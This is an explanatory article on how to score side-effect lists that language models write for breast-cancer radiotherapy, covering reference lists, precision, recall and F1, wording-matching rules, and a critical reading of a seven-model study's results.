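# Side-effect lists written by language models: false items, missing items and the balance between them

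## Side-effect lists written by language models

A side-effect list names the unwanted effects a treatment may have on a patient. Clinicians, hospitals and drug regulators have long compiled these lists by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now write one in seconds for any treatment a user describes. The list usually reads well, but it may include effects the treatment does not cause and omit some that it does.

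Consider a 58-year-old woman who had cancer in her left breast. Surgeons took out the tumour and kept the breast, and she then had radiotherapy to the breast and the nearby lymph nodes. Her doctor pastes a summary of her record into a chatbot, asks for the side effects of the radiotherapy, and gets this:

- fatigue
- redness and peeling of the skin
- swelling of the breast
- lymphoedema (swelling of the arm from trapped fluid)
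- cystitis

The first four items are correct. Cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder, is an error because the bladder lies well outside the beam. Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, is missing, although the heart sits close behind the left breast and receives some of the dose. *Maternal Cardiovascular Outcomes of Pregnancy* reports that among 34,825 women who had radiotherapy for breast cancer, pericarditis was 1.61 times as frequent after treatment on the left side as on the right.

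In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. Several wrongly listed cystitis and blood in the urine as side effects of breast radiotherapy, and many omitted pericarditis, a real side effect.

Judging whether a model's list has wrong or missing items requires a reference list, which is the set of side effects that experts or official documents accept for a given treatment. An unsupported item is an effect that the model lists but the reference does not include, and an omission is an effect in the reference that the model leaves out.

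### Where such lists are wanted

Before radiotherapy begins, a clinician has to explain the risks, and the patient signs a consent form. British hospitals can use the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy consent form for breast cancer* (2023). The clinician ticks the area and the side of the body, then goes through one page of early effects and one of late effects. Both pages sort the effects by frequency, from "expected" (50% to 100% of patients) to "rare" (under 1%), with a space for risks specific to the patient.

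Researchers have begun to test whether a model could draft such documents. The systematic review *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* found that 10 of 33 papers tried this. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that the direct evidence in surgery consists of simulations and document analyses, and that none of those studies showed that patients understood more.

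Specialists can rate a text highly even when it contains false statements. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, three rheumatologists at Beijing Tongren Hospital scored consent texts for 70 patients without knowing whether a model or a physician had written them. They preferred the model's texts, which had a median score of 60 against 50 for the physicians', but 27.1% of the model's texts contained hallucinations and none of the physicians' did. The study covered drugs for rheumatic disease at a single hospital, so the percentage may not apply to cancer drugs.

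Doctors also need side-effect lists for follow-up care after cancer treatment. About 18.6 million people in the United States were living with a history of cancer in early 2025, and Seah and colleagues cite a forecast of more than 26 million by 2040. Many of them move from a cancer specialist to a family doctor, who then has to know which delayed effects to watch for. Family doctors often report that they do not know enough about these effects.

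Patients also ask chatbots for these lists themselves. About a third of US adults use chatbots for health information, according to a poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported in Health Tech World's *Third of US adults use AI for health information, survey finds* (2026). Among cancer patients, chatbots appeal most to those kept from a professional by money, language or distance, according to The Cancer Letter's *As cancer patients use AI chatbots, dangers lurk* (2025). Some patients use the answers to prepare for an appointment, which the cancer biologist Carlo Maley praises in the American Association for Cancer Research's *AI Empowers Patients to Navigate Cancer Care* (2026). Patients who ask for a list themselves may act on it before anyone with medical training has seen it.

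### How a model writes a list

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the user's request and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one (in the simplest setting, the most probable), adds it to the text and runs the model again. One token marks the end of the answer, and the answer is essentially complete when the software picks it, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes other stopping rules that developers can add, including a maximum number of tokens, a time limit or a check for repetition.

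After each item in a list, the text can continue to another item or end. A list of twelve side effects stops there because the model produced the end token after the twelfth item, so the list's length doesn't show that the model "knows" twelve.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied the internal workings of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as they named three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the models first raised the scores of all the answers, including those already given. Their later layers then lowered the scores of the answers already given, so that a new answer scored highest. Adding noise to either the subject of the question or the earlier answers sharply changed the models' predictions.

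Yan and Jia analysed only the cases in which all three answers were correct, so their findings describe how models produce correct short lists. Side-effect lists are longer, and their items are often phrases. Still, the steps Yan and Jia found amount to recalling items and avoiding repeats. Neither involves looking anything up, and a bladder effect strongly associated with the word "radiation" could plausibly score well even when the word in the patient's record is "breast".

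A free-form list is one that the model writes from memory, with no set of permitted items. Seah and colleagues used a free-form request for the short- and long-term side effects of the patient's radiation treatment, one per line and without commentary. Alternatively, the model can select from a checked list. The request then also includes side effects that clinicians have approved, and the model picks those that apply to the patient. In this case there were 31, from brachial plexopathy (damage to the nerves of the arm) to temporary hair loss. The model might still write one that is not on the list, such as cystitis, but a simple program can compare the output with the permitted names and remove anything else. The model may still pick an approved effect that does not fit the patient or miss one that does.

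### What breast radiotherapy can and cannot cause

Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with high-energy x-rays or particles that also damage healthy cells, so most of its side effects appear where the beam goes. The American Cancer Society's *Radiation Therapy Side Effects* gives the example of radiotherapy to the hip, which does not cause hair loss on the head. Radiation to the breast can affect the skin, the breast itself, the ribs, the lungs, the heart and the nerves to the arm. Radiation to the pelvis can affect the rectum and the bladder, where it can cause cystitis and blood in the urine. Fatigue is an exception because it can follow treatment almost anywhere in the body, so a rule that rejects every effect outside the beam would wrongly reject it.

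The risk to the heart also depends on the radiation dose. *Chest Radiotherapy Associated Cardiotoxicity* (Agarwal, Gonzales-Uribe and Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which the risk of a major coronary event, such as a heart attack, rose by 7.4% for every gray (the unit of absorbed dose) to the heart. Holding a deep breath during treatment roughly halves the average dose to the heart, because the lungs expand and the heart moves away from the chest wall. If the risk rises linearly, reducing the dose from 4 gray to 2 would cut the added risk from about 30% to about 15%.

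Older studies found chronic pericarditis in 7% to 20% of patients after chest radiotherapy, and modern techniques have made it less common. So the omission in the example is serious because of the harm pericarditis can cause rather than how often it occurs.

Clinicians divide side effects by when they appear. Early effects, such as fatigue and sore skin, start during treatment or soon after it. According to the British consent form, they usually clear up within two to six months of the last session. The National Cancer Institute's *Radiation for Breast Cancer* defines late effects as those that begin six months or more after treatment and continue for months or years. They include lymphoedema, heart and lung problems and, rarely, a second cancer. The border between early and late effects is not sharp. Pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, tends to appear three to six months after treatment,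 and the British form lists it as an early effect.

Early and late side effects of radiotherapy have different biology. *Dissociation Between Acute and Late Radiation Toxicity* explains that whether a tissue responds early or late depends on how its cells renew themselves and how sensitive it is to the size of each session's dose. The study followed 78 patients with head and neck cancer and found no evidence that a bad reaction during treatment predicted late effects a year later, though it was small enough to have missed up to a fourfold difference. A patient may therefore learn little about late effects from a list that covers the early ones well.

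Five breast treatments recur in the evidence. The areas and usual occasions below follow the American Cancer Society's *Radiation for Breast Cancer*.

| Treatment | Area that receives radiation | Usual occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Partial breast | The place where the tumour was | After breast-conserving surgery for a small tumour, with no cancer in the lymph nodes |
| Breast only | The whole breast, sometimes with an extra dose where the tumour was | After breast-conserving surgery |
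| Breast and nodes | The whole breast and lymph nodes in the armpit, above the collarbone or near the breastbone | After breast-conserving surgery, when cancer has reached the nodes |
| Chest wall | The chest where the breast was | After mastectomy (removal of the breast), for instance when the tumour was larger than 5 cm |
| Chest wall and nodes | The chest wall and the same groups of nodes | After mastectomy, when cancer has reached the nodes |

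The correct list of side effects depends on the treatment. Radiation to the armpit nodes can cause lymphoedema, and radiation to the node regions can, very rarely, damage the nerves to the arm. "Breast shrinkage" belongs on the list after whole-breast treatment but not after a mastectomy without reconstruction. If the record describes the treatment only as "radiation", neither a model nor a doctor can tell which list applies.

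### Kinds of wrong item

Cystitis is an implausible item in a list of side effects of breast radiotherapy, because the treatment acts too far from the bladder to cause it. Anyone who knows the anatomy can reject it without looking it up.

Other items are possible but unsupported. If the model had listed shoulder stiffness or the loss of milk production in the treated breast, either would have counted as an error, because neither is among the 31 effects that Seah and colleagues' clinicians approved. Yet both are on the Royal College of Radiologists' consent form. That form doesn't mention pericarditis, only a higher risk of heart disease in later life. If the form were used as the reference, leaving out pericarditis, the model's most serious omission, might not count as an omission.

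The share of unsupported items that turn out to be sound depends on the task and the reference, but it can be large. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) compared treatment plans that two models wrote for breast cancer patients with the plans of hospital teams. Expert reviewers judged 47% to 78% of the models' additional treatments clinically appropriate. This range can't be used as an estimate for free-form side-effect lists, because the study covered treatments and the models could draw on retrieved documents. It does show that an item missing from the reference isn't necessarily false.

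A list can also wrongly include a side effect of another treatment. Many breast cancer patients also have chemotherapy, which can make the hair on the head fall out. That hair loss doesn't belong in a list of radiotherapy effects, even though the patient may well experience it. Radiotherapy UK's *Breast cancer* warns that a symptom that appears during radiotherapy may come from a different part of the treatment.

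Some items repeat an effect in different words, such as "fatigue" and "tiredness", which adds length but no information. Repeats are harder to identify than they seem because clinicians also draw fine distinctions. The 31 approved effects, for example, include separate entries for breast pain, nipple pain and breast discomfort. Vague items such as "complications" or "skin problems" are rarely false, but nobody can check them against a specific entry, and patients can't tell from them what to watch for.

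Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different combinations of these faults. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to mean a plausible falsehood. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply it to any misleading medical content, and *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) also counts omissions. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) includes statements that an expert cannot verify, and notes that the field has no single working definition. Here the word means only a listed side effect that the patient's treatment does not cause, stated as though it did. This definition excludes omissions and any unsupported item that no one has shown to be false.

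### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers summarise how a list compares with its reference. Precision is the share of listed items that are in the reference. Recall is the share of reference items that the model listed. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model lists 10 side effects, 8 of them correct, and the reference list has 25, a realistic number for breast radiotherapy, precision is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80, and recall is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.46. This is closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average, 0.56, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall.

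F1 does not show whether precision or recall is low. Suppose the reference contains 25 side effects. A list of 10 items with 8 correct ones has 2 unsupported items and 17 omissions, giving a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.46. A list of 62 items with 20 correct ones has 42 unsupported items and 5 omissions. Its precision is 0.32 and its recall is 0.80, but its F1 is also 0.46 after rounding.

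## How to score a side-effect list against a reference

The same side-effect list can have high or low precision and recall depending on which effects the reference contains, which wordings count as the same effect, and who or what compares the list with the reference.

### Choosing a reference

A reference has to be specific to the patient's treatment. Seah and colleagues started with the consent forms of two academic medical centres. A team that included more than seven breast radiation oncologists used these forms to define the side effects of each of the five breast treatments, typically 20 to 30 per treatment. If the team had scored every patient against all 31 approved effects, a model would have earned credit for listing breast shrinkage after a mastectomy.

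Consent forms are a natural starting point for a reference, but they are not meant to list every side effect. Since a Supreme Court judgment in 2015, British doctors have had to tell patients about material risks, those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. A form that meets this standard can leave out effects that are real but trivial. Fear of litigation, however, encourages longer lists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *National standard site-specific radiotherapy consent forms* (2021) warns that a hospital with a short form may face claims that rely on another hospital's longer one.

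Hospitals also disagree about what to include. *Policies, Processes, and Principles of Informed Consent in Radiotherapy for Gynaecological Cancers* (2026) collected responses from 38 British radiotherapy departments. Forms written by individual departments listed at most 12 late effects, while the national form listed 25. A model that reproduced the national form exactly would therefore list at least 13 unsupported late effects when scored against a local form. Some forms don't allow a separate score for late effects. In a Korean survey, *Informed Consent in Radiation Oncology*, 14 of 47 institutions did not distinguish acute from chronic effects.

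The usual reference for drugs is the official label, but radiotherapy has no such label. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) compared the three side-effect sections of American labels across 1,164 drugs. The boxed warning covers the most serious effects, "Warnings and Precautions" covers clinically significant ones, and "Adverse Reactions" gives the overall profile. A scorer can use these sections to weight omissions by severity.

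Reading thousands of labels by hand is slow, so researchers have used computers to build databases from them. SIDER is one of the most widely used. In *PVLens*, Painter, Powell and Bate (2025) criticise its age and errors. Nobody has updated it since 2015. It lists "urine output" as a side effect, and its identifier for the cholesterol drug Lescol now belongs to the antiviral remdesivir. It also merges the three sections of the label, so a user can't tell a boxed warning from a minor side effect.

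Extracting side effects from drug labels often goes wrong because labels mention many conditions that the drug does not cause. When Wu and colleagues searched boxed warnings for medical terms, "HIV infection" came up often for antivirals, some of which treat it. The search software also ignored the letter A in "hepatitis A", so the term matched every mention of hepatitis.

SIDER's successors are larger. OnSIDES contains more than 3.6 million pairs of a drug and a side effect. Ashhad, Mashkova and colleagues (2026) built SIDEKICK from more than 50,000 labels with the help of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reference built this way may contain the same kinds of mistake as the lists being scored, so somebody should first check a sample of its entries against the labels.

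Painter and colleagues checked their own database, PVLens, which uses dictionaries instead of a language model. Pharmacy students and a drug safety scientist compared its entries with 97 labels and accepted 83% of the side effects it had extracted, so about one in six was wrong. Painter and colleagues reported that PVLens missed under 2% of the terms in the labels. The true share is probably higher, because reviewers had suggested 1,012 additional terms and the team counted only the 79 it could map to a standard vocabulary.

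A panel of experts can cover any treatment in as much detail as its organisers want. For the British consent forms, one or two specialists gather side effects from clinical trials, other forms and colleagues' experience, and at least four experts from different hospitals then revise and approve the list.

| Reference | Coverage | Detail | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent forms | Radiotherapy and other procedures; may omit minor effects | Often frequency and onset | The British forms have a review every three years |
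| Drug labels | One product each; no radiotherapy | Three sections that differ in severity | Changes as new safety findings emerge |
| Databases built from labels | Thousands of drugs; no radiotherapy | Standard terms, with some extraction errors | SIDER stopped in 2015; its successors can process new labels |
| Expert panels | Any treatment | Whatever the organisers ask for | Only as current as the panel's last review |

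For breast radiotherapy, a sensible starting point for the reference list is a recent consent form that separates early from late effects. A panel then adds to it. For a drug, the starting point is the current label, unless the test covers too many drugs for anyone to read all the labels.

### Effects that the reference leaves out

Because a real side effect that the reference lacks counts as an error, measured precision can be lower than true precision. Suppose a model lists 10 effects, of which 8 are in the reference, and the other two are shoulder stiffness and cystitis. Measured precision is 0.80, but true precision is 0.90, because radiotherapy to the breast can cause shoulder stiffness. If the entries in the reference are themselves correct, the general relation is:

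true precision = measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × share of unsupported items that are true

The correction is larger when measured precision is low. If half of the unsupported items are true, a precision of 0.80 becomes 0.90, while one of 0.32 becomes 0.66. An incomplete reference therefore lowers measured precision most for models with many unsupported items, and it can change which of two models scores higher.

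An incomplete reference can make recall look too low or too high. If a model lists 8 of the 25 effects in the reference, its recall is 0.32. If the reference omits one effect that the model listed, recall against the complete reference is 9 ÷ 26, or 0.35. If the reference instead omits five effects that the model also missed, recall against the complete reference is 8 ÷ 30, or 0.27.

Shoulder stiffness is a good test of the breast study's vocabulary because it is missing from the 31 approved effects but appears in several clinical sources besides the British consent form. eviQ's *Patient information*, from Australia, lists it as a less common short-term effect. Cancer Research UK's *Radiotherapy for breast cancer* lists stiffness and pain in the arm and shoulder that usually improve when treatment finishes, and Breast Cancer Now's *Side effects of radiotherapy* mentions stiffness both during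 and after treatment. *Side effects*, from the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', includes a stiff shoulder among very rare long-term effects and adds that surgery can also cause it. The sources disagree about how common it is and how long it lasts, but all agree that radiotherapy can cause it, so a scorer should count it as correct.

Other missing effects need more judgement:

- **Loss of milk production.** The British form notes that surgery may contribute, but this is a true effect for a patient who still has the breast.
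- **Itching.** The British form includes it, but "radiation dermatitis" is among the 31 effects and arguably covers it. The problem here is wording, and the reference may not be incomplete at all.
- **Rib pain.** Guy's and St Thomas' lists it and explains that radiotherapy can make the ribs brittle. The 31 effects include only rib fracture, which is a more specific injury.

The British form also omits some of the 31, namely hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid), nausea, a low blood count, mastitis, poor wound healing and skin ulcers. Neither list is complete, so a model that drew on both would lose precision when scored against either.

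Pooling reduces this problem. Researchers who test search engines developed the method because nobody can judge every document in a large collection. They judge only the documents that at least one search engine returned. For side effects, it could work as follows:

1. Gather candidate effects of one treatment from consent forms, patient leaflets, trial reports and the lists of every model in the test.
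2. Merge different wordings of the same effect and hide where each candidate came from.
3. Ask at least two clinicians to rate each candidate independently as an established effect, a possible effect or an effect the treatment does not cause.
4. Ask another clinician to settle disagreements.
5. Score every model again with the new reference.

The models' lists belong in the pool because they contain the items whose status is in doubt. Patient questionnaires may add less than expected. *Do Patient-Reported Outcome Measures (PROMs) Used Within Radiotherapy Clinical Trials* compared ten questionnaires with the effects on the British breast form. Only one included a question about hair loss in the treatment area, although most patients can expect it.

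Clinicians should rate the candidates independently because even trained reviewers often differ. In the PVLens check, two reviewers read each label and agreed on whether to include a term 77% of the time. The review took about 57 hours for 97 labels with some 60 terms each, not counting the adjudicator's time. At that pace, rating 60 candidates for each of five breast treatments would take about three hours. It would actually take longer because deciding whether radiation causes an effect is harder than finding a term in a label, but that is still little work for a study of seven models.

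A pool misses any effect that none of its sources proposed. It also favours the models that contributed to it, because a model tested later may list a true effect that nobody has rated. The scorer can calculate precision twice, once counting unrated items as errors and once counting them as correct. If the existing ratings are right, true precision lies between the two.

### Matching the wording

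Models rarely use the exact words of the reference, so a scorer should match "tiredness" with "fatigue" and "inflammation of the lung" with "pneumonitis". For drugs, a scorer can use MedDRA, the dictionary regulators use to code side effects. Its editors group synonyms under preferred terms, and two phrases with the same preferred term can count as the same effect. Version 19.0 has 75,818 low-level terms and 21,920 preferred terms. This method settles many cases but not all. Ashhad and colleagues object that MedDRA groups terms for ease of retrieval and may put biologically distinct conditions together.

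The scorer should decide in advance how to treat terms that are broader or narrower than the reference entry. "Heart attack" is narrower than the entry "cardiovascular disease", so accepting it seems reasonable. "Heart problems" is broader than "pericarditis" (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and wouldn't prompt a doctor to check for it, so it should not earn credit.

People and models apply such rules differently. In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) compared human and model judgements about whether one statement covered another. In most disagreements, the people accepted a match that the models rejected. In one case, the models rejected an answer that described a town correctly but left out the county given in the reference, while the people accepted it.

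A single line may also contain two effects. The chatbot in the opening example wrote "redness and peeling of the skin", but the 31 effects include radiation dermatitis and skin blistering or peeling as separate entries. If the scorer doesn't split the line first, the list may get credit for only one of them.

Repeats cause the opposite problem, because several listed items can match one reference effect. One-to-one matching prevents this by allowing each item and each reference effect in at most one pair. A program calculates how similar every possible pair is, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses this method and counts every unpaired item as incorrect.

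The rule for counting repeated effects can change a score considerably. Suppose the reference has 25 effects, including "breast pain". A model lists 10 items: "breast pain", "pain in the treated breast", "sore breast", five other correct effects and two unsupported ones.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every matching item counts in both scores | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 | 0.46 |
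| Every matching item counts in precision, but each reference effect counts once in recall | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 | 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 | 0.37 |
| One-to-one matching, with repeats as errors | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Merge repeats, then match one-to-one | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 | 0.36 |

The rule in the top row is wrong because it counts three phrasings of breast pain as three effects. Plain one-to-one matching avoids this but treats the repeat "sore breast" as the same kind of error as cystitis. Merging repeats before matching is better, and the scorer can report the number of repeats separately.

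The scorer still has to decide what counts as a repeat. If the reference also contains "breast discomfort/sensitivity" and the scorer pairs "sore breast" with that entry, the merged list has 9 items, 7 of them correct. Precision is then 0.78 and recall 0.28.

Seah and colleagues describe no rule for scoring repeated effects. Their procedure collected the matching items from the tested model's list, and several items can match the same effect, so it is unclear whether listing breast pain in three different phrasings would have raised a model's recall.

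### Checking the matching model

The breast study produced hundreds of lists from seven models, 21 patients and four prompts. Seah and colleagues used a second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to decide whether each listed item meant the same as an item in the reference. They compared its decisions with human judgement on 30 examples and found 96% agreement. They concluded that the matching was highly reliable and did not materially affect their results.

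The check does not support such a firm conclusion. If each example is a whole list, 30 examples cannot give 96% agreement, since 28 agreements would be 93% and 29 would be 97%. The percentage may refer to individual items, but the paper does not report how many there were. If it does mean 29 of 30 lists, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99%.

A single percentage also combines two kinds of error. A false match, such as accepting "skin problems" for "skin ulceration", raises both precision and recall. A missed match lowers both. The table shows how much the scores of the two lists with the same F1 in the previous section could change if the matching model got 4% of the items wrong. The reference has 25 effects, and each false match falls on an effect that the list had not already covered.

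| List | No matching errors | All errors are false matches | All errors are missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 8 correct | Precision 0.80, recall 0.32 | Precision 0.84, recall 0.34 | Precision 0.76, recall 0.30 |
| 62 items, 20 correct | Precision 0.32, recall 0.80 | Precision 0.36, recall 0.90 | Precision 0.28, recall 0.70 |

Precision changes by 4 points for either list. Recall changes by less than 2 points for the short list and by 10 for the long one, because the matching model makes more decisions about a longer list while the reference stays the same size. Checking mostly short lists could therefore miss a large recall error for a model that writes long ones.

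The way the scorer poses the question also matters. Seah and colleagues gave o4-mini a complete list and asked which items were in the reference. Ardestani and colleagues tested a similar approach on general-knowledge questions whose answers were long lists with supporting text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash compared all the facts in one prompt, only 36% of the matches it reported were correct in one set of questions and 23% in another. The authors then used the same model in a procedure that picked out a few candidates for each reference fact and checked only those. The figures rose to 78% and 69%. (Another language model judged which matches were correct, after the authors had compared its judgements with their own on a sample.)

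Many of the errors with the single prompt happened because Gemini matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. Seah and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any match that was not in the tested model's list. Their items are also short phrases, which are easier to compare. Their error rate is probably much lower than the rates in the general-knowledge test, but the 30 examples are the only direct evidence.

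The model that did the matching, o4-mini, was also one of the seven models under test. If it counts its own phrasing as a match more readily than that of other models, its scores are too high. Repeating the matching with a model from another company would show whether this happened.

A stronger check would sample individual items from the lists of every tested model and include extra items that almost match a reference effect. Two clinicians would judge the items without seeing the matching model's decisions, and the study would report false and missed matches separately. Measuring an error rate of about 4% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 370 independent decisions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 list items for their check.

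Judging a matching model's agreement with clinicians requires knowing how well the clinicians agree with each other. Ardestani and colleagues, who did the human grading themselves, reached a kappa of 0.83 on one set of questions and 0.85 on another. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. If two people often disagree about whether "sore breast" means "breast pain", a matching model that agrees with one of them will sometimes disagree with the other.

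### What to report

Precision and recall are easier to interpret next to the length of the list. If a paper leaves out the length, a reader can estimate it:

list length ≈ recall × number of effects in the reference ÷ precision

In the breast study, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B had a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.15. With a reference of 25 effects, the formula gives about 78 items. This figure is rough because it uses averages over 21 patients and depends on how repeats were counted. Still, it suggests a list about three times as long as the reference, which is hard to see from the two scores alone.

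An evaluator who saves time by checking only the statements that the model and the reference share cannot detect invented effects. Suppose two models each list 8 of the 25 effects in a reference, and the second model also lists 40 false ones. Both models score 100%, because the 8 shared statements are accurate and the false effects are never checked. Recall is also the same for both, at 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32. Precision is 1.00 for the first model but 8 ÷ 48, or 0.17, for the second. Accuracy on shared statements is still useful for checking details, such as whether a model correctly describes lymphoedema as a late effect.

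Implausible items should be counted separately, because precision applies the same penalty to cystitis in a breast list as to a real effect that the reference lacks. Seah and colleagues do not report this count, although it need not take long. The Royal College of Radiologists has a glossary that groups side effects by part of the body. A program could use it to flag any urinary or bowel problem in a breast list, and a clinician could confirm that the flagged items are implausible. The program would not flag tiredness, which is in the glossary's general group.

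Missing pericarditis lowers recall as much as missing a change in the colour of the areola. A scorer can correct for this by reporting recall separately for serious and minor effects. The breast study's reference records how common each effect is and when it appears, but not how severe it is, and frequency is a poor substitute for severity. The study's recall figures for common and rare effects are averages over all four prompts. Two of those prompts included the approved effects, so the figures do not describe free-form lists alone.

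Averages over patients need confidence intervals. Seah and colleagues used a bootstrap, which draws 21 patients at random from the original 21, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After many draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium, average precision was 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.75. The interval reflects differences among the patients, but not errors in the reference or the matching, or the variation that might appear if the same model answered the same prompt again. Patients with the same treatment also share a reference list, so the 21 results are less independent than the bootstrap requires.

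The method of averaging can also change the F1 score. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B had an average precision and an average recall of 0.37, and their harmonic mean is also 0.37, but its reported average F1 was 0.34. The reported figure is lower because it is an average of the patients' separate F1 scores, and F1 is low for any patient whose precision and recall are far apart.

The checklist below uses the chatbot's answer from the opening example, which listed four correct effects and one incorrect one, cystitis. The reference is a hypothetical list of 25 effects.

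| What to report | Opening example |
|---|---|
| Source, date and size of the reference, and the treatment it covers | 25 effects of radiotherapy to the breast and nodes; source and date to be stated |
| Length of the list before and after splitting lines and merging repeats | 5 lines, 6 items |
| Matching rule, with rates of false and missed matches | One-to-one after splitting and merging; matched by hand |
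| Correct items, unsupported items and omissions | 5, 1 and 20 |
| Precision, recall and F1 | 0.83, 0.20 and 0.32 |
| Unsupported items that experts judge to be true | None |
| Implausible items | 1 (cystitis) |
| Recall by severity, frequency and onset, or the serious omissions by name | Pericarditis, pneumonitis and radiation-induced cancer, among others |
| Confidence intervals and the method of averaging | Not applicable to a single list |

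## What studies found when models listed side effects freely

Seah and colleagues counted both the unsupported items and the omissions in each list, which few studies of medical answers do. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* found only five studies that assessed both accuracy and completeness.

### The patients, the prompt and the models

The 21 patients in the breast study are fictional. Breast cancer specialists wrote 18 of the profiles for earlier research, and the other three came from a public collection of invented cancer cases. Seah and colleagues formatted them all like electronic health records, with fields for the patient's age, diagnoses, earlier cancer treatments, current drugs and latest oncologist visit. GPT-5 filled in any missing fields with plausible details, and the team checked that it had not added a new cancer or anything about the radiotherapy.

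Each profile has two versions. The base version mentions "radiation" but not the treated area. The specified version is identical except that it adds the area in brackets, as in "radiation (chest wall and nodes)". In real records, a doctor may describe the area several paragraphs later, abbreviate it or leave the reader to infer it from the operation, so scores might be lower on real notes.

The free-form prompt told the model to "list the short- and long-term side effects of the patient's radiation treatment". It gave no example and set no length.

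Five of the seven models are small open models from 2024 that a hospital could run on its own computers: Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium. The other two, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.3, run on remote servers. Each model answered each prompt once, in at most 1,000 tokens. The open models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same list every time. The OpenAI models do not offer this setting, so a second run might have produced a different list.

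### The scores

The table gives the average scores for the free-form prompt, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Seah and colleagues did not report how long the lists were, so the second column gives an estimate based on the average precision and recall, using the formula in the previous section and a reference list of 25 effects.

| Model | Estimated items | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
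| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78 | 0.47 (0.42–0.53) | 0.15 (0.13–0.16) | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 0.25 (0.23–0.26) | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 0.37 (0.31–0.44) | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) | 0.34 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 14 | 0.37 (0.33–0.43) | 0.64 (0.52–0.75) | 0.42 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 0.57 (0.55–0.60) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 19 | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 0.68 |

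These list lengths are rough estimates. If the reference list had 20 effects instead of 25, the estimate would be 63 items for LLaMA and 15 for GPT-5.3. With 30 effects, it would be 94 and 23. The estimates are least reliable for Qwen and Phi, whose F1 scores are well below the harmonic means of their average precision and recall (0.42 against 0.47 for Phi). This suggests that their lists varied a great deal between patients.

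For a patient whose reference list has 25 effects, GPT-5.3 would on average list about 15 correct effects and 4 unsupported ones, and omit 10. Gemma would list about 6 correct effects and 1 or 2 unsupported ones, and omit 19. LLaMA would list about 12 correct effects and 67 unsupported ones, and still omit 13. Even the best free-form lists left out about four in ten of the effects that the clinicians considered relevant.

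Seah and colleagues do not say whether these scores come from the base profiles, the specified ones or both. A model given a base profile may list effects of the wrong breast treatment, but such errors are too few to explain LLaMA's score. If a patient's reference contains at least 20 of the 31 approved effects, at most 11 approved effects can be wrong for that patient, and LLaMA's lists had dozens of unsupported items.

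### Whether precision and recall trade off

Seah and colleagues describe the free-form results as a trade-off in which some models are more accurate and others cover more side effects. This fits the extremes among the five small models, where Gemma has the highest precision and lowest recall, and LLaMA has the lowest precision and highest recall.

The two OpenAI models are exceptions to the trade-off between precision and recall, since both beat LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Phi on both measures. Only Gemma is more precise than GPT-5.3, at 0.81 against 0.79, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. GPT-5.3's lists are about 11 items longer than Gemma's and contain about 9 more correct effects.

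GPT-5.3 covered more of the reference in about 19 items than LLaMA did in about 78. Replacing LLaMA with GPT-5.3 gives both fewer unsupported items and fewer omissions, so LLaMA's level of coverage does not require its errors. A single model may still lose precision when it lists more effects, but showing this would take lists of different lengths from the same model, not a comparison between models.

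### Whether low precision means invention

Seah and colleagues interpret LLaMA's low precision as a sign of substantial hallucination. They give cystitis and blood in the urine as examples and write that "several models" made the mistake, but they don't report how many lists contained either one. Three models might each have made the mistake once, or they might have made it for every patient.

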